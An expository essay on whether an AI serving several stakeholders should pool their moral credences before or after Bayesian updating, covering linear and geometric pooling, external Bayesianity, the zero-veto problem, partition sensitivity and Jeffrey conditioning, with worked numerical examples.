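# Should an AI combine moral and stakeholder views before or after learning new evidence?

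## Two orders of learning and combining, and why they can differ

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises or acts for many people has to work with more than one moral view. Its users, its developers and the people its actions affect disagree about ethics, and even one careful person may be unsure which moral theory is right. Two fields are relevant to this problem. The study of moral uncertainty is about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. The study of opinion pooling, which statisticians, economists and philosophers share, is about how to combine several people's probabilities into one set.

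In both fields, a system that receives new evidence can learn and combine in either order. It can merge the views and then update the merged view on the evidence, which Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, calls aggregate-then-update. Or it can update each view separately and then merge the results, which Yang calls update-then-aggregate. With plain averaging, the most familiar way of merging, the two procedures usually give different results, and the difference can be large enough to change what the system does.

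*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a small case of the first procedure. A firefighting robot in a burning hospital can reach only one of two rooms. One holds an unconscious patient, and the other holds a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need because the country is under blockade. The robot starts with a weight of 0.6 on utilitarianism (the right act is the one whose consequences bring the most well-being, counting everyone equally) and 0.4 on deontology (an ethics of duties and prohibitions). These weights represent the shares of people who favour each theory, and the designers merge them before the robot encounters a fire. In the corridor, the robot has too little time and computing power to forecast how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the weight on the utilitarian judgement of the insulin room by 0.1 and rescale, which reduces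 it from 0.6 to about 0.13. No one asks the people whose views set the original weights how each of them would have responded to the robot's situation.

### What an AI may have to combine

The weights in the robot example are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A person can have a credence in a factual claim or in a moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the difference with a woman who has £20. She could eat out, or she could buy four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. An AI acting on her behalf would need credences in both factual claims and moral theories.

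It would also need values, because moral theories differ over which option is best and how much is at stake. An option's choiceworthiness is a number for how good or right it is according to a moral theory. A common proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to multiply each theory's number by the credence in that theory, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. When the parties are people, utilities (numbers for the strength of a preference) take the place of choiceworthiness.

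Sometimes the AI gets verdicts or policies instead of credences or values. A verdict is a judgment such as "impermissible", and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A bare verdict contains no probabilities, so an AI that has merged ten verdicts into one cannot revise the result when it learns new evidence; it has to ask again. A policy may already include a response to the evidence, but only if whoever wrote it foresaw that evidence. Credences are the input with a standard rule of revision, and the difference between the two orders is easiest to see with them.

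### Learning, pooling and commuting

The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization, or Bayesian updating, which replaces each credence with the credence conditional on the new evidence. Each hypothesis has a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The new credence in a hypothesis is its old credence multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the new credences sum to one.

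A pooling rule combines several parties' credences into one set. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives the example of three epidemiologists whose credences that polio will be gone by 2030 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average, which is 0.5 with equal weights. Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric average for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With equal weights, the geometric average is the cube root of the product of the three credences, which is 0.438 for "gone" and 0.458 for "not gone". Rescaling raises the credence in "gone" to 0.49.

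*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines linear and geometric pooling for collections of agents. It adds the sensible condition that dividing an agent into identical subagents that share its weight should leave the pool unchanged. Both rules meet this condition, so a lobby cannot gain influence by registering as two lobbies with the same total weight.

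Two operations commute when doing them in either order gives the same result. Doubling a number and adding three do not commute: starting from 5, one order ends at 13 and the other at 16. For pooling and learning, write $F$ for the pooling rule, $P_1, \dots, P_n$ for the parties' credences, and a superscript $E$ for conditionalization on the evidence $E$. The two commute if

$$F(P_1^E, \dots, P_n^E) = F(P_1, \dots, P_n)^E.$$

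A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if, whenever all parties learn the same evidence, combining their views before or after learning it gives the same result. Economists have other names for this property, including "dynamic rationality". Geometric pooling has it, but linear pooling has it only when one party has all the weight.

### The running example

Stakeholder A has credence 0.8 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in a rights-based theory, on which some ways of treating a person are wrong however much good they do. Stakeholder B has the reverse credences. Then a piece of moral evidence arrives, which A and B agree has probability 0.2 if utilitarianism is true and 0.8 if the rights-based theory is true. The AI combines A's and B's credences by linear pooling, with equal weights.

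If the AI combines first, it averages 0.8 and 0.2 to get 0.5. Updating then multiplies 0.5 by 0.2 for utilitarianism, giving 0.1, and 0.5 by 0.8 for the rights-based theory, giving 0.4. Utilitarianism's share of the total is 0.1 out of 0.5, or 0.2.

Now suppose each stakeholder learns first. For A, the two products are 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8, both 0.16, so A ends at 0.5. For B, they are 0.04 and 0.64, so B ends at 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.059. The average of 0.5 and 0.059 is about 0.279.

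| Credence in utilitarianism | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| Combine first, then update | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Update first, then combine | – | 0.279 |

An AI that follows utilitarian advice only above a credence of 0.25 will follow it in one case and not in the other. Such a threshold need not be arbitrary. If utilitarianism puts the act it recommends 3 units of choiceworthiness above the alternative, and the rights-based theory puts the same act 1 unit below, then at credence $c$ in utilitarianism the expected advantage of the act is $3c - (1 - c)$, or $4c - 1$. That is positive exactly when $c$ is above 0.25. (The sum assumes that the two theories' units are comparable, which is itself a matter of dispute.)

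Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that if the order affects the result, someone who controls a piece of information can steer the group by choosing when to disclose it. Here, a person who wanted the AI to take the utilitarian option would release the evidence before the pooling, and an opponent would withhold it until afterwards. In a legal example from Elkin and Pettigrew, a company's board is liable for an injury if its collective credence that the product would cause one was above some threshold. With a rule that does not commute, whether the board is liable may depend on how its credence is worked out, even though the members and the evidence are the same.

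The two orders give different answers because A and B gave the evidence different probabilities before it arrived. A gave it 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, and B gave it 0.68. Update-then-aggregate does not use these figures and averages the updated probabilities, 0.5 and 0.059, with equal weights. Aggregate-then-update uses them implicitly, since its answer of 0.2 is the average of 0.5 and 0.059 with weights of 0.32 and 0.68. Using those weights in update-then-aggregate would also remove the difference.

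For two parties the size of the gap has a simple formula. Let $w$ be A's weight, $p$ and $q$ the probabilities that A and B gave the evidence beforehand, and $a$ and $b$ their credences in utilitarianism afterwards. Then update-then-aggregate exceeds aggregate-then-update by

$$\frac{w(1-w)(a-b)(q-p)}{wp + (1-w)q}.$$

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.25 × 0.441 × 0.36 / 0.5, or 0.079. It vanishes if one party has all the weight, if the parties agree about utilitarianism once the evidence is in, or if they found the evidence equally probable. Elkin and Pettigrew list the same three exceptions when they state a 1964 theorem on linear pooling.

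Agreement on the probability of the evidence is the most useful of them, because it can hold among people who disagree about much else. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) works through a political case. Three people all give probability 0.7 to the claim that population ageing is straining health care and pensions. They differ over whether the country needs new immigration policies, and give probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to both claims being true. If they learn that the claim about ageing is true, each divides their probability for both claims by 0.7. Their new credences in the need for immigration policies are 0.857, 0.714 and 0.429, which average 0.667. Averaging first gives 0.467 for both claims together, and dividing that by 0.7 also gives 0.667. Parties will seldom agree on the probability of moral evidence. If two parties start with different credences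 in two theories, and the evidence is more probable on one theory than on the other, they must give it different probabilities, as A and B do.

In extreme cases, the two orders can give very different results. Yang imagines two experts on a disease outbreak. Alice gives 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Equal linear pooling after the update puts 0.5 on "mild". Pooling first puts 0.05 on "mild" and 0.5 on "severe", and the update raises "mild" only to 0.09. Pooling after the update loses the information that Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, because her updated probabilities no longer show it.

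### What can count as evidence

For moral theories, evidence means what MacAskill and his co-authors call "moral information", which is anything that should change a person's degree of belief in some fundamental moral proposition. This includes experiences, arguments and intuitions as well as knowledge of moral facts. Three kinds of moral information matter for an AI that serves stakeholders.

News that a vaccine works better than expected changes what utilitarianism recommends, but the news is equally likely whether utilitarianism or the rights-based theory is true, so a credence of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A fact about consequences is evidence about the theories themselves only if some further premise connects it to them. For example, someone who thinks people must be able to live by a true morality would lower their credence in utilitarianism on learning that its most faithful followers burn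 out. In the burning hospital example, the facts make the robot's forecast for one room unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil lower the weight on utilitarianism for that room and leave it at 0.6 for the other. The arithmetic is the same as in conditionalization, but the weight measures how far to rely on the theory's output for that room, not whether the theory is true.

A considered moral intuition fits the running example better. Most people, on reflection, judge it wrong to kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs. We would expect careful people to make that judgement if the rights-based theory is true, but it would need to be explained away if utilitarianism is true. We could represent this difference with likelihoods of 0.8 under the rights-based theory and 0.2 under utilitarianism, though no experiment will supply these numbers. A utilitarian may reply that upbringing and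 evolution would have produced the intuition whichever theory was true. The more that reply succeeds, the closer the two likelihoods become and the weaker the intuition is as evidence.

Testimony is the easiest to put into numbers. MacAskill and colleagues consider the head of a foundation with $10 million to give, who has a credence of 1% that better conditions for farmed hens matter morally and thinks the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90% of the time. Suppose she checks and finds that the majority thinks the hens matter. Beforehand, there was a 0.9% chance that the majority would think this and be right (1% × 90%), and a 9.9% chance that it would think this and be wrong (99% × 10%). Her credence should therefore rise to 0.9 out of 10.8, or 8.3%. If the majority had held the opposite view, her credence should have fallen to 0.11%. The rise is enough to redirect the money from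 a malaria charity to a campaign for hens. The charity would produce the equivalent of 100,000 years of healthy human life, while the campaign's expected benefit rises from the equivalent of 38,000 years to more than 300,000. If she thought the majority was right only 70% of the time, neither answer would change her decision.

A stakeholder's testimony works in the same way, except that the stakeholder's reliability replaces the philosophers'. But if stakeholder A's opinion is already in the pool, an AI that also treats A's statement of that opinion as evidence counts it twice.

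### Estimating the truth and representing people

Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic grounds for a pooling rule, on which the collective opinion should reflect the evidence or track the truth, from procedural grounds, on which it should represent the individual opinions fairly. These grounds can favor different rules when some people are better judges than others. For example, a panel of climate experts that wants the most accurate forecast should give more weight to its more competent members, but it may have to weight all members equally if it wants to report their opinions fairly.

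The same distinction gives 0.2 and 0.279 different meanings. If the AI is estimating which moral theory is true, the 0.5 it starts with is its own best guess, and the evidence bears on that guess as on any other belief. B's having anticipated the evidence better than A is then relevant. If the AI is representing A and B, it should represent what they think now. Their current views are 0.5 and 0.059, so an AI that owes them equal weight should report 0.279. Reporting 0.2 would count B more than twice as heavily as A, which A never agreed to. An AI that polls its stakeholders once and then updates only its own merged view will drift in the same way from what a new poll would find.

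The purpose does not settle which pooling rule to use, because specialists disagree about whether linear pooling has an epistemic justification. Dietrich and List hold that it has a procedural justification but no epistemic one. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, grants that linear pooling does not commute with conditionalization but reports an epistemic argument for it. The argument is that, on suitable measures of accuracy, if a group pools in any other way, there is some alternative set of credences that every member expects to be more accurate than the pool.

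Designers can also switch from one purpose to the other without noticing. In the robot's case, 0.6 began as a share of the population. If each of those people is certain of their own theory, learning first changes nobody's credence, because conditionalization cannot change a credence of 1 or 0. The average then stays at 0.6 whatever the robot meets in the corridor. If their views are merged first, the figure drops to 0.13 for the insulin room, because the calculation now treats a share of the population as one agent's uncertainty.

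## 1964 to 1986: the proof that geometric averages commute with learning

Statisticians came to this question through the study of expert advice rather than ethics. A client who consults several engineers gets several probability distributions for the same unknown quantity and needs one to act on. If experimental results are due next week, the client must also decide whether to combine the distributions before or after updating on those results.

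Albert Madansky, a statistician at the RAND Corporation (an American research institute), gave the question its lasting form in a 1964 memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He proposed, as an axiom of group rationality, that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, which is why he called such groups "externally" Bayesian. The members can still disagree, provided that the view they act on responds to evidence as a single Bayesian's would. Madansky considered both groups that can amend their procedure along the way and groups that cannot, but the theorems of the next two decades mostly concern fixed procedures.

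The property also has practical advantages. Howard Raiffa observed in 1968 that if the order of pooling and updating matters, panel members can try to increase their influence by insisting that the group pool its opinions before it knows the outcome of an experiment (cited in Faria and Smith, 1997, *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*). An externally Bayesian rule gives the same result in either order, so members have no reason to argue about it. Christian Genest added in 1984 that with such a rule, members need not meet again after the data come in, because anyone who has the pooled opinion can update it.

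Several people worked on versions of the condition in the meantime. Kevin McConway studied it in 1978 for problems with a countable list of possibilities. Weerahandi and Zidek (1978), in *Pooling prior distributions*, studied how to merge opinions held before the data arrive. In *Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling* (1984), they and Genest called the condition "prior-to-posterior coherence" and showed that it leads to a weighted geometric average when combined with a Pareto criterion, a requirement to respect agreement among the members. Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, used axioms about experts' probabilities for an event to derive a formula that also multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

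Michael Bacharach had introduced the geometric pool in 1972, before these results, and Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, credit Peter Hammond with both the rule and the observation that it meets Madansky's condition. Nobody had settled which other rules meet the condition until Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) did so in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, under some conditions that matter a good deal for moral theories.

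### The proof

Moral evidence seldom rules a theory out. It favours some theories over others, so the definition of external Bayesianity has to cover graded likelihoods as well as events that either happen or do not. Write $L(t)$ for the likelihood of theory $t$. A party with credences $P_i$ who learns the evidence moves to

$$P_i^L(t) = \frac{P_i(t)\,L(t)}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \sum_s P_i(s)\,L(s).$$

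Here $m_i$ is the probability that party $i$ gave the evidence beforehand, which in the running example was 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B. External Bayesianity is the earlier equation with $L$ in place of the event $E$, and it must hold for every $L$:

$$F(P_1^L, \dots, P_n^L) = F(P_1, \dots, P_n)^L.$$

The definition uses the same $L$ for everyone, so it applies only when all parties receive the same evidence and interpret it the same way.

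Geometric pooling gives theory $t$ a score of $P_1(t)^{w_1} \cdots P_n(t)^{w_n}$ and then rescales the scores. If the parties learn first, the score becomes

$$\prod_i \left(\frac{P_i(t)\,L(t)}{m_i}\right)^{w_i} = \frac{\prod_i P_i(t)^{w_i} \; L(t)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n}}{\prod_i m_i^{w_i}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every theory, so rescaling removes it. If the weights sum to one, the exponent on $L(t)$ is one. The result is the old pooled score multiplied by the likelihood, which is what the AI gets by pooling first and updating afterwards. Dietrich and List give essentially this proof.

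With two theories, it is easier to follow in odds, the ratio of one credence to the other. Geometric pooling then takes the geometric average of the parties' odds. A starts with odds of 4 on utilitarianism and B with odds of 1/4, so the pool has odds of 1, a credence of 0.5. The evidence is a quarter as probable under utilitarianism as under the rights-based theory, so it divides anyone's odds by four. If the AI pools first, the odds go from 1 to 1/4, which is a credence of 0.2. If A and B learn first, their odds become 1 and 1/16, whose geometric average is again 1/4. Both orders give 0.2, where linear pooling gave 0.2 and 0.279. (That linear pooling shares one of its answers with geometric pooling is an accident of the numbers. A and B are mirror images, so both rules start them at 0.5.)

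Why does the proof fail for linear pooling? Linear pooling adds the parties' terms, and the $m_i$ no longer come out as a common factor:

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{P_i(t)\,L(t)}{m_i} = L(t) \sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i} P_i(t).$$

Averaging after the evidence therefore gives the same result as averaging before it, if each party's weight is first divided by the probability that party gave the evidence. In the example, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.68 because A thought the evidence improbable. That is an odd reason to give A more weight if the aim is to find the true theory.

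Geometric pooling also fails if the weights do not sum to one, because the evidence then has the wrong exponent. Suppose the AI multiplies the credences of A and B, which gives each a weight of one. The pool again starts at 0.5. Pooling first still ends at 0.2, but learning first ends at 1/17, or about 0.059, because the same evidence divides the odds by four twice. That would be right only if A and B had each brought separate private evidence of the same strength. With weights of a quarter each, learning first gives 1/3, as if the evidence had half its force. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that weights of one half each are the only ones that work for two parties with equal say.

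The one exception is evidence that rules out some theories without favoring any of the others. In that case $L$ is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power doesn't change it, so both orders give the same result whatever the weights add up to. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, calls this weaker property invariance by hypothesis elimination. A designer who tested a pooling rule only on such evidence could miss the double counting.

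The result is in everyday use outside ethics. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) lists methods for merging readings from several sensors, including covariance intersection, which is a case of geometric pooling. *LLM-Prior* (2025) presents a framework in which language models supply the starting probabilities for statistical analyses. The framework uses geometric rather than linear pooling, chiefly because geometric pooling commutes with updating. Still, Koliander and colleagues report that no pooling rule has won general acceptance, and the conditions on the theorem show why.

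### What the 1986 theorem assumes

The proof shows that geometric pooling commutes with learning. It does not show that nothing else does. For that, Genest and his co-authors needed further assumptions, which Faria and Smith set out. All credences are positive. There are at least four distinct possibilities with positive probability. And, apart from rescaling, the pooled value at a point depends only on that point and on the parties' credences there. For moral theories, this last condition means that the score for utilitarianism may depend on how much each party believes utilitarianism, and on the fact that it is utilitarianism, but not on how the parties divide the rest of their credence. Under these assumptions every externally Bayesian rule has the form

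$$F(P_1, \dots, P_n)(t) \propto g(t) \prod_i P_i(t)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $g$ is a fixed positive function of the theory.

The theorem requires more than two theories, as the running example shows. Suppose the AI takes the ordinary average of the parties' odds on utilitarianism. A's odds of 4 and B's odds of 0.25 average to 2.125, a credence of 0.68. The evidence divides both parties' odds by four, so it also divides their average by four, and the AI ends with a credence of 0.347 whether it averages before or after learning. This rule commutes with learning even though it isn't geometric. However, it favours whichever theory's odds the AI averages. If the AI had averaged the odds on the rights-based theory instead, that theory would have received the initial credence of 0.68. Geometric averaging gives the same answer whichever theory's odds the AI uses.

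Even with four or more theories, the formula allows some strange rules, partly because of the factor $g$. For example, a designer could use $g$ to always double utilitarianism's score. In the running example, the pool would then start at 2/3 and end at 1/3, whether pooling came before or after learning. But if A and B both had credence 0.5 in utilitarianism, the pool would still be 2/3, because the designer's own opinion would count as an extra vote. Requiring the pool to match the parties' credences whenever they all agree excludes $g$.

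The weights must sum to one, but the theorem doesn't require them to be positive. If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of −1, the AI squares A's odds and divides by B's. This pooling still commutes with learning, even though B's support for a theory lowers the theory's pooled odds. Roche rules out negative weights with a monotonicity condition: if every party finds one hypothesis less probable than another, the pooled view should not rank it as more probable.

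Dropping the condition on single points opens a more interesting gap. Faria and Smith call the condition "a strong and rather arbitrary requirement", particularly when the opinions concern several variables at once. Without it, Dietrich and List explain, the weights may depend on the whole set of opinions, as long as they are the same for any two sets that a shared update connects. The weights could depend on the ratios between people's odds, for example, because shared evidence changes everyone's odds but not these ratios. A's odds on utilitarianism are sixteen times B's both before the evidence and after it (1 against 1/16). In a larger group, an AI could therefore give less weight to anyone whose odds lie far from everyone else's, and it would still get the same result whether it combined the opinions before or after updating.

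Roche constructs another rule of this sort, in which a party's weight can vary from one hypothesis to the next. The rule compares each party's view of a hypothesis with their view of a fixed reference hypothesis, and it stays externally Bayesian if the parties' weights sum to one for each of the other hypotheses. An AI could use it to give a Kant scholar more say about Kantian ethics than about utilitarianism. By contrast, Dietrich and List note that if the weights in linear pooling differ from claim to claim, the results can fail to be probabilities.

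Russell and colleagues close these gaps differently. They require pooling to commute only with evidence that rules possibilities out, and they drop the condition on single points. They assume instead that small changes in the parties' credences make only small changes in the pool, and that the rule is neutral, meaning that swapping the credences of two possibilities also swaps their pooled credences. With at least three possibilities, the argument runs as follows.

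1. Let everyone learn that one of two theories is true. Because pooling commutes with that step, the pooled ratio between the two can depend only on the parties' own ratios between them.
2. By neutrality, the same function turns the parties' ratios into the pooled ratio for every pair of theories.
3. The ratio of the first theory to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. The function must therefore turn products into products.
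4. The only continuous functions that do this multiply together fixed powers of the parties' ratios, and that is weighted geometric pooling. Continuity at zero also excludes negative powers.

The weights in this result need not sum to one, because with yes-or-no evidence the order of combining and learning doesn't matter whatever their sum. They must sum to one if the pool is also required to keep any set of credences that everyone fully shares. A neutral rule cannot give anyone extra say on the theory they know best, so the Kant scholar gets no extra weight on Kantian ethics. But a designer who wants a rule that treats all theories alike, and wants the order not to matter, has very few rules to choose from.

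### A single zero is a veto

If one party gives a theory zero credence, the theory's geometric score is zero, however strongly everyone else believes it, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Conditionalization cannot raise a credence of zero, so no later evidence will change this. If every theory gets zero credence from at least one party, all the scores are zero and cannot be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for credences that are all positive.

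A single credence of zero makes the geometric pool zero, however large the group. Suppose 100 parties have equal weights, and 99 of them have credence 0.99 in some theory while one has credence zero. Linear pooling gives 0.98, but geometric pooling gives zero. If the dissenter's credence were one in a million instead, the geometric pool would be 0.988, close to the majority's 0.99. The dissenter's credence would have to be about $10^{-198}$ to pull the pool down to 0.5. The rule is mathematically continuous, but nobody filling in a questionnaire about ethics can distinguish $10^{-198}$ from zero, even though the choice between them changes the pooled credence from 0.5 to zero.

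A veto is sometimes appropriate. Russell and colleagues consider the possibility that someone who gives a claim zero credence has evidence that rules it out. If one board member has seen the factory burn down, the board should not average her certainty with her colleagues' optimism. It is hard to see what evidence could rule out a moral theory in the same way. A stakeholder who gives utilitarianism zero credence is more likely to be expressing conviction, or rounding, than to have learnt something that settles the matter for everyone.

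The obvious repair is to replace every zero with a small positive number, or floor. In a large group, almost any reasonable floor will do, but in a small one the choice can decide the result. If B has credence 0.99 in a theory and A's zero becomes 0.01, the equally weighted pool is 0.5. If A's zero becomes one in a million, the pool is about 0.01. The AI must also apply the floor only once, at the start. If it raises low credences to the floor again after each update, it changes them for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and combining views before learning can again give a different result from combining them after.

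### Dividing a theory changes the result

Suppose the AI asks A and B about two families of moral theory, consequentialism (which judges acts by their consequences and includes utilitarianism) and deontology. A has credence 0.5 in each. B has 0.8 in consequentialism and 0.2 in deontology. With equal weights, the geometric averages are $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.632$ and $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.316$, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to sum to 1.

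The AI's designers now divide consequentialism into two versions. Act-consequentialism judges each act by its own consequences, and rule-consequentialism judges acts by rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Neither A nor B has changed their mind about anything, but all of A's credence in consequentialism turns out to be in act-consequentialism, and all of B's in rule-consequentialism.

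| | Act-consequentialism | Rule-consequentialism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Deontology now gets all the probability, although A thinks it at most 50% likely and B thinks it improbable. An AI would favour consequentialism by two to one if it used the short list, but would be certain that consequentialism is false if it used the longer one.

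The zeros make the case extreme, but the effect does not need them. Suppose A puts 90% of their consequentialist credence in the first version and 10% in the second, while B does the reverse. Consequentialism as a whole then falls from 2/3 to 6/11, or about 0.545. In general, let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the shares of A's and B's consequentialist credence that go to version $j$. Division multiplies the total score of consequentialism by

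$$\sum_j \sqrt{a_j b_j},$$

which is 1 if A and B divide the theory in the same proportions and less than 1 otherwise. With shares of 90% and 10% against 10% and 90%, it is 0.6. So dividing a theory can lower its pooled credence and can never raise it. A family of theories loses ground when its supporters disagree about the details, and anyone who draws up the list can weaken a rival family by dividing it where its supporters are at odds. Geometric pooling is proof against dividing one party into identical subagents, but not against this.

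Linear pooling is unaffected by the split. The two versions receive 0.25 and 0.4, which add up to 0.65, the average of A's 0.5 and B's 0.8 for undivided consequentialism. Merging possibilities and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then merging, which McConway called the marginalisation property. In 1981 he showed that a pooling rule has this property exactly when the pooled credence in a claim depends only on the parties' credences in that claim. With three or more possibilities, linear pooling is the only rule that has the property and also keeps any opinion all the parties share. Dietrich and List see the property as a safeguard against manipulation, since nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda.

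Linear pooling commutes with marginalisation, which changes how finely we describe the possibilities, while geometric pooling commutes with learning. Russell and colleagues show that no rule commutes with both, except rules that give one party all the weight.

One response is to deny that a group must have either property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an objection from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. This seems right for reports, since a summary of what stakeholders think can be fair and useful without being anyone's belief. The objection is less convincing for a group, or an AI, that acts on its pooled credences, and *Groupthink* gives an example involving money.

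The board of Acme Corp consists of two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these probabilities. Both regard the two outcomes as independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give that a probability of 5/9, so the average is the same and the board accepts. Then the anvil factory fails. The broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs still give the balloon factory a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of success, so the board averages these to 1/2 and accepts. It has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet at the same price and payout on the balloon factory succeeding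 too, and the board would have lost the same amount.

The loss comes from averaging again after the news. The board's original average implied a probability of 5/9 for balloons if anvils failed, which makes the second bet a bad one. Acme would have avoided the loss if it had averaged once and then updated that average. The example is therefore an objection to linear pooling only when a group keeps asking its members for their current views, as an AI would if it wanted to keep representing its stakeholders.

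Geometric pooling also saves Acme, but it overrules every member on the first bet. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the probability that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2, and the board declines the bet. Every member had put that probability at 5/9 and wanted to accept. They agreed for different reasons, since one bloc expected the success to come from anvils and the other from balloons. Russell and colleagues argue that lumping the two cases together would discard information that bears on the later bets. But stakeholders who all hold the same credence in a claim would still want to know why an AI that acts for them has a different one. For groups of two, any rule that treats the members equally and commutes with learning will sometimes overrule a credence they share.

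Keeping the headings broad does not solve this problem. Suppose an argument counts against act-consequentialism but not rule-consequentialism. A and B may agree about its force against each version, but if A takes "consequentialism" to mean the act version and B takes it to mean the rule version, only A will count the argument against consequentialism. They then no longer share a likelihood for the broad heading, which the proof that geometric pooling commutes with learning requires. The list of theories has to be fine enough for everyone to agree how probable the evidence is under each entry, but someone may assign zero probability to any entry added for this purpose.

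## 2009 to 2023: evidence that is uncertain, private or read differently

Geometric pooling gives the same result before or after learning when all parties learn the same thing, are certain of it, and agree how probable it was on each theory. A committee watching a series of coin tosses meets those conditions. People with moral evidence often don't, because they may be unsure what they have learned from an intuition, they have had different experiences, and they may disagree about which theory a shared experience favours.

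### Evidence that nobody is sure of

Conditionalization takes the credence in whatever a person learns to 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that experience is rarely so clear. In his example, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (2017), retell, someone sees a friend's coat by candlelight. It looks blue, and the credence in "blue" goes up, but not to 1. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Jeffrey conditioning. If an experience moves the credence in a claim $E$ to $x$, the new credence in a theory $t$ is

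$$P'(t) = x\,P(t \mid E) + (1-x)\,P(t \mid \text{not } E).$$

The credences in $t$ given $E$ and given not-$E$ stay the same, and only the weights on them change. When $x = 1$, the rule is ordinary conditionalization.

For a moral case, let $E$ be the claim that careful people would still condemn the organ transplant after full reflection. As in the running example, A and B agree that $E$ has probability 0.2 if utilitarianism is true and 0.8 if the rights-based theory is true, so A starts with credence 0.32 in $E$ and B with 0.68. They then attend a long seminar in which most people, but not all, continue to condemn the transplant.

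To compare pooling before the seminar with pooling after it, we need to say what it means for A and B to learn the same thing there. We could require the seminar to multiply their odds on $E$ by the same factor. The alternative is to require them to finish with the same credence in $E$, say 0.8, but then the seminar moved A a long way and B only a little, which suggests that they learned different things from it. Requiring the same factor is also the right choice for pooling, because Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proved that a rule is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning on shared ratios of new to old odds.

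To see why, suppose the seminar in the example multiplies everyone's odds on $E$ by four. Ordinary evidence would do the same if it were four times as probable when $E$ is true as when $E$ is false. The relative likelihood of such evidence is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 under utilitarianism and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 under the rights-based theory. The seminar therefore multiplies anyone's odds on utilitarianism by 1.6/3.4, or 0.47. A's odds go from 4 to 1.88 and B's from 0.25 to 0.118. The geometric average of the new odds is 0.47, which is a credence of 0.32. An AI that pools first starts with odds of 1 and also ends at 0.47.

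A shared end point would not have this effect in general. Suppose A and B both finish 80% sure of $E$. Given $E$, A has credence 0.9 in utilitarianism and B has 0.1, while given not-$E$ each has 0.5. Geometric pooling over the four combinations of theory and claim then gives $E$ a credence of 0.71, because A and B disagree about which theory goes with it. An AI that pooled beforehand and then moved its credence in $E$ to 0.8 would remain at 0.8.

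Describing evidence by odds ratios also answers an older complaint about Jeffrey conditioning. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that two people who agree in the morning, and then have the same experiences in a different order, may disagree in the evening. Hartry Field showed in 1978 that this cannot happen if each experience fixes the factor by which the odds change, rather than the resulting probabilities.

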